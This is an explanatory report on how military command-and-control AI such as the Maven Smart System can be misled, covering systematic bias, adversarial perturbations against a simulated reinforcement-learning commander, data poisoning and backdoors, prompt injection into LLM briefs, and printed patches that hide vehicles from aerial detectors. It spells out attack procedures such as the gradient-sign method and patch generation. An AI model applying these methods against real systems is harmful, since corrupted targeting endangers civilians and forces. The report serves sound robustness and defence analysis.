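# Robustness of Military Command-and-Control AI to Information Attacks and Systematic Bias

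## How AI supports military command, and how it can be misled

Command and control, or C2, is the process and systems a commander uses to learn the situation, decide, and direct forces. It includes the radar operator's report, the map at headquarters, and the order that sends an aircraft to a target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support software to the 1970s. Early programs followed rules that people had written. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same figures. More recent programs learn patterns from large amounts of data. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers identifications, targets or plans, which a human accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon,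 by contrast, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on.

How far a commander can rely on such software depends on its robustness, meaning how well it maintains its performance when its inputs are noisy, unlike its training data, or deliberately altered. An information attack is a deliberate change to what an AI system learns from or receives, which an enemy can make by intrusion, physical deception or planted material. Software also makes errors with no enemy involved, and the most troublesome of these come from systematic bias, which is error that leans in one direction and so does not cancel out as more data come in.

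### One decision, from sensor to order

The Maven Smart System, the main US platform for this work, is a convenient example because the Pentagon and its contractors have shown parts of it publicly. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military units. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. More than 20,000 people reportedly used the system in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users in 2026, based on Palantir's statement that the user base doubles every six months.

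Suppose a commander has to decide whether to strike a vehicle on a road. The process starts with drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. No staff could look at all of that data. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery.

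The material then has to reach one database. Many military sensors store data in their own formats, and analysts used to walk between terminals collecting printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time and analysing it took about 3 percent. Maven puts data from these sources on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians in the area.

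Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled images, then search the video and satellite pictures for vehicles, buildings and people. The system can also combine evidence from different kinds of sensor into one judgement, which is called sensor fusion. For example, a radar return and a drone image of the same spot support a firmer identification together than either does alone. The display shows a yellow box around each object the model detects.

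A staff officer looks at the box and accepts or corrects the label. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also in use by this point. According to BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (2026), officials fed data from Maven into such models to identify possible targets, and often used them to help compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. If the officer selects the vehicle as a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander approves, the order goes out from the same screen, and the sensors turn back to the road to show the damage.

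Maven is designed to put everything on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, and described a "golden thread" from sensor data to decision, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

A 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha shows how much depends on human judgement after software detects a possible target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs that night from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and from interviews by the US broadcaster NPR. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor told NPR that he and two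 friends were driving home from work at an olive press; the friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but judging who was inside and what they meant to do required more than the detection.

### What the speed figures measure

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise everything from finding a target to firing live rounds at it. The best-known claim about the system, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco based this on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on observing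 one development exercise. She deliberately left out operational detail because the system was in use, and the comparison, which is between practice targets and a real war, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The finding is decent evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show how often the smaller cell is right.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to CSIS. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Defense Department officials put the number at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours and say the system processes about 6 million pages of text each day. The total was 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was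 betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that planning a thousand strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (summarised by Stan, 2026, in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If this vendor's figure is accurate, the planner has 14.4 seconds per strike. According to Probasco, the Army wants firing units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, which would give each member of a twenty-person cell 72 seconds per decision if they split the work evenly.

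Sources disagree about whether this speed reduces accuracy. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, because people still validate the labels and the interface makes that easy. Sankar likewise says that AI does not pick the targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each package that mistakes will follow. The speed figures do not resolve this disagreement, because they count strikes, pages and staff rather than correct identifications. Accuracy figures are scarcer. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. This comparison does not show how accurate people are when they check the software's labels in a hurry.

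The software also keeps changing. Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven until autumn 2026, when the Pentagon dropped the model after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Sankar lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements and says the switch had no operational impact. But evaluators can learn little about the new models' weaknesses from tests of Claude.

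Other armed forces are building the same kind of chain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated target recommendations in Gaza. NATO allies use Maven. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe a French product with a built-in wargame and a Chinese call for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. They also quote, and reject, a Russian statement that AI could bring about "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Even after a thousand tosses of a fair coin show that heads comes up about half the time, the next toss is still unknown, and an enemy's next move is harder to forecast.

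### Where failures enter the chain

An attacker can target the sensors, changing what the system receives. Old methods still work, such as building a wooden decoy tank or covering a real one with a net. Some feeds also carry data that anyone can add. Wood and colleagues describe another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, whose inputs include social media posts and the radio signals ships use to announce their identity and position. An attacker can put false posts or ship positions into such a system without breaking into it.

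Recognition models are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input calculated to make a model give a wrong output. The simplest kind of model takes an image as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results to get a score for "tank". Suppose there are *d* numbers, all with weights of size *w*, some positive and some negative. An attacker who shifts each number by a tiny amount *ε* in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by *εwd*. Random noise of the same strength partly cancels out, so it typically moves the score by only *εw√d*. For a million numbers, the calculated change moves the score a thousand times as far as the noise does, though both look like faint grain to the eye. Modern recognition models are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the method to work.

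In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and can compute which way to change each input number to fool it. An attacker without access to the model must make a black-box attack, usually by building a substitute and hoping that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the original. They often do, but this is less reliable than a white-box attack. An enemy in wartime will seldom have the real model, so white-box experiments tend to overstate the danger unless the model has leaked or is public.

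Other failures begin before the system is deployed. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One form creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. A model with a backdoor might label every vehicle correctly except those with a certain mark on the roof. Ordinary tests would miss this because testers would not know to include the mark.

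Skewed training data does similar damage by accident. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may not find them in Germany or Russia, where towns look different from above. A mild form of this problem appeared in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where detection got worse when the weather changed. Soldiers noticed the decline and began working with the developers to improve the algorithm, but Probasco and colleagues warn that operators cannot always see when performance drops.

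The database passes on any errors in its records, whether an enemy planted them or a clerk failed to update an entry. Language models add two more dangers, prompt injection and hallucination. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the user's request and the documents for analysis reach the model as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Six million pages a day, or about 70 a second, is far too many for people to screen first. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, and it can occur without an attacker. Both dangers matter most in the one-page brief, because a commander who reads it has usually not read the material it summarizes.

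The last failures come from how people use the machine. Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice. A review they cite found that people made more of these errors when a machine's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied between high and low. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Telling officers to distrust the machine would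 therefore not solve the problem, and experiments on officers' trust have begun to measure both faults.

### Why a shared error does not average out

Commanders have a traditional protection against bad information, which is to ask for more of it. Against random error this works well. Suppose *n* sources each report how far along a road a missile launcher stands. Each report equals the true position, plus a bias *b* that all the sources share, plus a random error of its own. The random errors are independent of one another, average zero, and have variance *s*² (so that *s* is their typical size). When a staff officer averages the reports, the shared bias passes through untouched, because the average of *n* copies of *b* is *b*. The random errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. The mean squared error of the combined estimate is the sum of the two:

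mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

Its square root gives the typical error in metres. With *s* = 100 m and *b* = 50 m the results are as follows.

| Number of sources | Random error of the average | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 112 m |
| 4 | 50 m | 71 m |
| 25 | 20 m | 54 m |
| 100 | 10 m | 51 m |

Increasing the number of sources from one to 25 cuts the random error by four fifths but the total error by only about half. Increasing it from 25 to 100 cuts the total error by another three metres. Adding more sources never brings the total error below 50 m.

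Worse, the bias makes the officer overconfident. An officer with 25 reports can estimate the random error from their scatter, and would conclude that the average is accurate to about 20 m, or 40 m to be safe. The launcher is typically 50 m away from that average. The scatter does not reveal *b*, because every report has moved by the same amount. More data therefore make the officer surer of a wrong position, and the only way to find the bias is to compare some reports with positions known from other sources. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, made this point in practical terms when he told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

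The same logic applies to identification. If three sensors each mistake a bus for a missile carrier one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If one model interprets all three feeds and tends to misidentify that kind of bus, the chance that all three are wrong can rise towards one in ten, while the display still shows three confirmations. Merging eight or ten systems into one therefore carries a risk that the speed figures don't measure. The old systems were slow, but they had different faults, and a discrepancy between two printouts could make somebody stop. Feldstein's second worry about the Iran campaign was that, with so much of the integration in one piece of software, small design flaws can have outsized effects.

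An attacker who can corrupt a shared source creates the error that *b* stands for, so attack and bias can be analysed together. Corrupting sources one at a time achieves little per intrusion. If the attacker shifts 5 of the 25 reports by 50 m and the rest have no bias, the average moves by only 10 m. A single intrusion that shifts all 25 by corrupting something they depend on, such as the map reference, the recognition model or the database entry, moves the average by the full 50 m. Defences against attack and accidental bias differ in one respect. An accidental bias tends to stay constant, so engineers can measure it on a test range and subtract it. This may not work against an attacker, who chooses the size, direction and timing of the error and can leave the system accurate through every trial.

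## A simulated battlefield commander fed altered reports

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested an attack on a simulated commander in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*. They trained a program to direct one side in a computer battle until it scored well, then altered the reports it received.

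The Army is interested in such programs because of how its staffs plan. Before a battle, officers write several courses of action, which are plans for which units go where and when, and play each one through against a few guesses at the enemy's plan. Time limits how many they can consider, and an AI assistant could generate many more. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), several of them from the same Army laboratory, expect software to do this while officers keep meaningful control of the decision. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy hides how mature real systems are from the public, so it is hard to tell how close any army is to having one. For now, games are one of the few places where outsiders can see what happens when someone attacks such a program.

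The Purdue program learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent (the program being trained) plays a game many thousands of times, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns each observation into an action. The Purdue program's policy is a neural network.

### The agent and its two battles

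The battles take place in StarCraft II, a commercial game in which players direct armies in real time. Researchers had already replaced the game's icons with military symbols and scaled the units' speed, range and damage to approximate real vehicles. Army experts at Fort Moore in Georgia devised the TigerClaw scenario, in which the agent commands the Blue force. Its tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the Red force defending the other side. In the NTC scenario, named after the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, Blue defends the fort against a Red advance.

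At each time step, the agent receives a 256 × 256 pixel map image showing the terrain and both sides' units, along with 287 other values such as unit type, health, position and game score. It then gives an order to one of five groups of Blue units. The group either does nothing or moves to attack one of nine regions of the map, firing at any enemy in range on the way. The network produces eight scores for each order: two for acting or doing nothing, three for left, centre or right, and three for top, centre or bottom. The program turns these scores into probabilities and draws the order from them, so the agent usually gives the highest-scoring order.

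In TigerClaw the agent earns 10 points for each Blue unit that crosses the riverbed and each Red unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each Blue unit that retreats or is destroyed. In NTC, only destroyed units affect the score, to encourage a defensive strategy. Dabholkar and colleagues trained agents for both scenarios with two standard algorithms, PPO and A3C. A PPO agent played about 134,000 battles and an A3C agent about 376,000, all with unaltered data.

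### A small change to every pixel

The attacker can change each battlefield observation before the agent receives it. The attacker also has a full copy of the policy network, so this is a white-box attack. At each time step, the attack runs as follows.

1. Feed the true observation *x* into the copy and note the output with the highest score. Call it *y*.
2. Compute the loss *L*, a number that is small when the network strongly favours *y* and grows as the network turns to other orders.
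3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every number in *x*, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Where the sign is plus, raise the number in *x* by a fixed amount *ε*. Where it is minus, lower it by *ε*.
5. Send the result, *x*′, to the agent.

In symbols:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

where *f* is the network. Researchers call this the fast gradient sign method and first used it against image classifiers. With an image, the attacker can use the correct label as *y*. A battle has no answer key, so Dabholkar and colleagues assumed that the order a trained agent prefers is the right one. This means the attack drives the agent away from its preferred order without choosing what replaces it. Strictly, the eight scores form three separate choices, but the researchers treated them as one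 list, which was quicker and still effective. They altered the map and the 287 values and left alone an input that marks which orders are legal.

The linear model described earlier shows how a small *ε* can overturn an order here. The map contains 65,536 numbers. Suppose the model's weights all have size 0.001 and its score measures how much it prefers one order to the next best. With *ε* = 0.05, the attack shifts the score by

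65,536 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 3.28

Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only

√65,536 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.013

If the preferred order leads by 2 points, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives it an 88 percent chance. Random changes leave that chance at about 88 percent. The attack turns the lead into a 1.28-point deficit, which lowers the chance to 22 percent.

### What the attack did to Blue

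The median reward across 100 battles at each setting fell steeply in most cases at *ε* = 0.05 and 0.08. Larger changes did more damage, but with diminishing returns. The researchers judged *ε* = 0.1 the best balance between harm and concealment.

In an undisturbed TigerClaw battle, Blue destroyed most of Red's troops within the first 100 time steps. With altered reports, the agent kept sending units to regions with no Red troops, and Red destroyed those units. Some groups moved back and forth around one spot, and others strayed from the aircraft, which Blue needs to win this scenario. Blue's aircraft finished with 2 percent of their health, while Red's finished with 77 percent. The researchers also compared the agent's most likely order with and without the altered reports at three moments in one battle. At step 10, the altered reports changed which region the agent targeted. At step 21,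 they turned an order to attack into an order to do nothing, and at step 100 they did the reverse.

The NTC agent failed in a less obvious way. It had learned to pursue Red aggressively, even though its task was defence, but when its reports were altered it withdrew towards the bottom of the map, away from Red's advance. Blue's losses rose only slightly, but Red came out in much better condition. An officer who watched only Blue's casualties might not have seen anything wrong. In both scenarios, Blue finished far fewer battles in better health than Red when the reports were altered.

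The attack was unreliable at small values of *ε*. Rewards varied widely from battle to battle, partly because the agent samples its orders from a probability distribution. Raising *ε* made the damage more consistent but also made the grain on the map easier to see.

The map was the main weak point. Altering only the map hurt most agents about as much as the full attack, while small changes to only the 287 other values reduced the reward slightly. The linear model suggests one reason, since 287 numbers with weights of 0.001 can shift its score by only 0.014. Real weights are not all equal, and the map also contains the terrain and troop positions on which the orders depend. Still, this attack would have far fewer numbers to alter if the network received those positions as a short list, though the researchers did not test such a network.

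### Why half-trained agents resisted better

The attack did far less damage to the A3C agent on TigerClaw than to the other agents, even with *ε* above 0.1. However, the A3C agent also earned a much lower reward than the PPO agent when there was no attack. To test whether the algorithm explained the resistance, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for 1 million time steps instead of about 40 million, so that it scored about as well as the A3C agent. It resisted the attack similarly, which suggests that resistance depends on how much an agent has learned rather than on the algorithm.

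The researchers attribute this to what they call flatness. They measured the loss at 10,000 random points within 0.1 of a single observation. For the two weak agents the loss was mostly close to zero, so the agents would have given the same order almost anywhere in that range, even if an attack had moved the observation slightly.

This measurement is limited evidence, because random points don't reliably show what a calculated change can do. The agents' orders are stronger evidence. Over five battles, the attack left the A3C agent's orders almost unchanged and only slightly altered those of the half-trained PPO agent. But the attack takes a single step based on the slope at the starting point, and when that slope is close to zero, it gives little information about points further away. The researchers chose a single step because it needs less computing than stronger methods. A multi-step search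 might have found changes that this attack missed.

A simpler explanation is that an agent that has learned little barely responds to the map, so altering the map has little effect. Training makes the agent sensitive to details that matter, and the attack exploits that sensitivity. A program that always ordered the same charge would be unaffected by altered maps but would lose most of its battles. Robustness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent performs when its map is unaltered.

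### How far the experiment resembles war

The easiest assumption to relax is that the attacker has full knowledge. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker trains a substitute policy in the target's environment. To do this against a military system, an attacker would need a copy of the simulator or a good imitation of it.

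Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of agents without training a substitute model to imitate them. Each agent had its own view, and the 22 tasks included six StarCraft combat scenarios. One of their attacks records what the agents observe, sometimes for as few as 1,000 time steps, and trains a network to predict each agent's view from its teammates' views. It then alters the views to make these predictions as wrong as possible. Agents that should concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy may then disagree about which enemy that is. In several tasks, this attack matched or beat one that had learned to imitate the agents' policy.

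Another of their attacks shifts each agent's input at right angles to the shift in every other agent's, without reading the data. With two agents that each receive two numbers, for example, it could add *ε* to both of one agent's numbers, and add *ε* to one of its teammate's numbers while subtracting it from the other. Neither attack applies directly to the Purdue agent, which commands from a single picture and has no teammates to disagree with, but both suggest that keeping a model secret is weak protection.

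All these attackers can alter the agent's inputs, but Andam and colleagues say they did not study how an attacker would gain that ability. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest that an enemy could compromise sensors on the battlefield. But a sensor typically reports a detail such as the position of a tank, and other software would draw the map from many such reports. To add a faint pattern to all 65,536 pixels, an intruder would probably have to reach the connection between the finished map and the agent. By 2026, AI models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes a break-in easier than it was at the time of the experiment. Attackers still need a route into a closed military network, and an intruder who got that far could do cruder damage, such as deleting enemy units from the map.

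In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, propose three criteria for a realistic attack. The altered observation should be one the environment could produce, the change should affect only a few values, as a faulty sensor would, and serious attacks should be rare. The Purdue attack does badly on all three, since it alters every pixel at every step and produces a grainy map that the game would probably never draw. Bissey and colleagues used the same gradient-sign method on a strategy game called CyberStrike, but changed one value at one moment. They then played the rest of the game and ranked inputs and moments by how much damage the change did. This is closer than the Purdue attack to what a tester needs before an army fields a system.

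The experiment also provides little evidence about false reports in the ordinary military sense, because the limit on *ε* caps the change to every number. A false report that moved a Red company from one crossing to the other would change a few pixels by a large amount, and nobody tested that on this agent.

The simulated enemy, Red, was also simple and followed a fixed script in both scenarios. An opponent who could adapt and knew that Blue was going the wrong way could exploit the mistake, so the damage in a real battle might be greater. But an agent trained against only one script may have learned brittle habits that broader training would remove, which would make the results too pessimistic. The experiment can't separate these effects.

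No officer reviewed the orders before Blue's units carried them out. Under the plans that Madison and colleagues describe, people would compare and approve courses of action. This could help if the officer has time to check each order against the map. The altered map looks normal to a person, so an order to attack an empty region would look strange. The withdrawal in the NTC scenario would be harder to question, because retreating from a stronger enemy is often sensible.

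### Training on altered inputs

Dabholkar and colleagues tested no defences, but they named adversarial training as a promising one. It involves attacking the agent during training so that it also learns to act well on altered observations. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested it on four simulated robots trained with PPO to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. The attacks included the gradient-sign method. With ordinary training, 95.8 percent of the robots reached their goals without an attack, but only 2.5 percent did under the worst of 21 attack settings.

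Ahmed then altered about 30 percent of the training examples and added a penalty whenever nearby observations led to different choices. Success under the worst setting rose to 59.2 percent. Further training to keep the robots' choices stable under random noise raised it to 77.5 percent. Success without an attack was 96.7 percent after the first change and 95.0 percent after the second, so the defence lowered it by about one percentage point at most.

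Another test in the same paper makes these gains less certain. Ahmed ran a more thorough attack, with ten steps and five random starting points, at *ε* = 0.20. The undefended robots still succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, although a single gradient-sign step of that size had cut their success rate to 2.5 percent. The more thorough attack should have done at least as much damage, which suggests that it missed the worst changes and that the defended robots' true worst-case success rate may also be lower than measured. Against this attack, the best defence gained 10 percentage points, compared with 75 in the headline result. Ahmed does not present the figures as a true worst case.

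Other work has found a much larger loss in ordinary performance. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained simulated walking robots against the strongest attacker they could construct, which cut the robots' ordinary reward by 32 to 72 percent. In theory the best policy under attack can also be the best policy without one, so the loss comes from the search for that policy. The strongest attacker makes many promising policies look terrible during training, and the learning process gets stuck on cautious, mediocre ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes how overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable and stop the agent learning, while the agent learns little from weak ones.

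Li, Lv and colleagues then used a milder attacker, which looks for changes that alter the robot's choice of action rather than ruin its total reward, along with some ordinary training. The table gives the average reward without an attack, then the reward under the worst of six attacks.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker in training | Milder attacker in training |
|---|---|---|---|
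| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The milder method keeps nearly all the ordinary reward, losing 4 percent on HalfCheetah and 7 percent on Ant and gaining on the other two robots. It is clearly the better tradeoff, but the worst attack still cut these robots' reward by 34 to 64 percent.

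The results of such tests depend heavily on the choice of attack. A robot trained with SA, an older defence in the same comparison, scored 4,875 points on Walker2d without an attack and 4,833 under an attack that searches for the change that most alters the robot's behaviour. Its score fell to 997 when the attacker trained a second agent to find the robot's weaknesses. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that several earlier defences, which made an agent's responses smoother, were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Researchers have since trained agents and learned attackers in alternation, so that each adapts to the other.

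Adversarial training may also make an agent less robust to natural changes in its inputs. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found this effect when comparing adversarially trained policies with ordinary ones. In a command system, such training could do more harm than good, because the system will face unfamiliar weather and terrain in every campaign but may seldom face a calculated perturbation.

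### Detecting altered inputs

Another defence leaves the agent unchanged and adds a detector that raises an alarm when an observation looks wrong. The simplest version learns what normal observations look like and flags those that differ too much. The main drawback is false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of unaltered observations, and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 time steps. Staff who see an alarm in most battles will soon ignore it.

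A detector can also check whether events fit together over time. Under the Bellman equation, which underlies much of reinforcement learning, the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. If someone alters the data, the observed sequence may no longer satisfy the equation. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such a detector for an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment, as in the Purdue experiment. It proves that the detector will, with high probability, catch the attack and avoid false alarms, even if the attack starts late or changes over time. The proof requires what the paper calls an "information advantage", and the guarantee holds only as the observation time grows without limit. TigerClaw was largely decided within 100 time steps, so an alarm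 that needs a long record could come too late.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors. He and colleagues generate perturbations that account for earlier ones, which would probably make them harder for a detector of sudden jumps to catch. A check across several observers may be harder to evade. Andam and colleagues built a network that predicts one agent's view from its teammates' views, and their attack works by making those predictions fail. A defender could use the same network to detect the attack. To evade this check, the attacker would have to keep the views consistent, which would make the attack much weaker.

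### Guarantees and their price

Neither training nor detection rules out a cleverer attack. Certification tries to do so by proving that no change below a certain size, however the attacker chooses it, can alter the agent's choice or push its reward below a given level. The usual method is randomised smoothing. The program adds random noise to the observation many times, runs the policy on each noisy copy, and takes the most common action. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the top action wins with probability *p*, that action is guaranteed not to change for any perturbation with total length up to

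*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With *σ* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.23.

Ahmed measured an average guaranteed radius of 0.141 for the best-defended policy on the path-finding robots. Each robot's observation has 75 numbers, so an attack that changes all of them by 0.20 has a length of 1.73, about 12 times that radius. Using the smoothed policy also cut the success rate without an attack from about 95 percent to about 65 percent. Ahmed therefore recommends using the ordinary version, to which the guarantee does not apply.

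Smoothing is harder to use on a large map. A change of 0.05 to each of 65,536 pixels has a length of 12.8. Guaranteeing that this change could not alter an order would require a *σ* of about 5.5, even if the top action won 99 percent of the time. That noise would be 110 times as large as the attacker's change to each pixel and would make the map unreadable. Smoothing could still suit agents that work from a short list of values.

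Recent work extends these guarantees from single actions to the reward for a whole episode. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute a level below which the expected result will not fall, with 99 percent confidence, as long as the attacker's changes stay within a total budget. They also looked for training that raises this floor. Their method makes the agent averse to risk by maximising roughly

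average reward − (*k*/2) × variance of the reward

where a larger *k* means more caution. Moderate caution usually raised the guaranteed level, especially for larger attack budgets, but too much lowered it again. One of their test problems, deciding when to repair a machine that wears out, shows why. A cautious agent repairs early, so a slightly false reading seldom changes its decision, but a very cautious agent wastes money on machines that still work. The other tests were landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent observes only a handful of numbers.

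## Hiding targets from aerial recognition and planting false ones

An attacker who can't break into a command network can still change what its sensors detect. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study done for the Pentagon at RAND, a US research organisation, tested how well this would work against software that searches for targets. The study is now dated because both recognition models and attacks have advanced, but it covers what an enemy could manage in the field, which most attack papers leave out.

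In its scenario, US forces (Blue) are looking for one valuable enemy asset. Blue has optical images, radar images and signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions). Analysts can look at only a small share of this material, so AI models search each feed, a fusion system combines their detections, and people check whatever it flags. This order helps the enemy (Red), because nobody looks at the asset if the models miss it.

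Red can hide the asset or flood Blue with false ones. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding. They did not examine how Red might get altered data into Blue's network, although several of their tests altered the data directly, as a best case for Red.

### How much the attacker needs to know

The first test used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. The RAND team trained a simple classifier that labelled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. They then altered images with the gradient-sign method, which the Purdue team had also used against its simulated commander, and varied what Red knew. When Red had no copy of Blue's model, it worked from a substitute.

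| What Red has | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the model (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Since the ten kinds of object are equally common, blind guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Even the least informed attacker reduced the model's accuracy to nearly that level. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its models' parameters and training data, but in their results complete secrecy kept Blue's accuracy only ten percentage points higher. The main benefit of secrecy was the extra work it gave Red, which had to collect and label its own images.

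These numbers don't predict how a targeting system would perform. Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and shows one object, whereas an aerial picture contains many small objects that the software first has to find. Red could also change every pixel of an image. The researchers acknowledge that Red's substitute may have resembled Blue's model more closely than it would in a war, because both sides' images came from the same uniform collection. When they blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under the black-box attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent. A different camera over a different country would probably have a larger effect than blurring.

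### Printed patches over the desert

In the field, Red can't change every pixel of an image, but it can put a printed pattern in view of the camera. An adversarial patch is a pattern calculated to make a recognition model fail when it appears in a scene. To make one, the attacker pastes a square of random colours into a training image, computes which colour changes would most increase the model's errors, makes those changes, and repeats with another image. The RAND team usually ran 150,000 rounds.

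For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The team had full knowledge of the detection models, which they had trained on satellite, aircraft and drone images.

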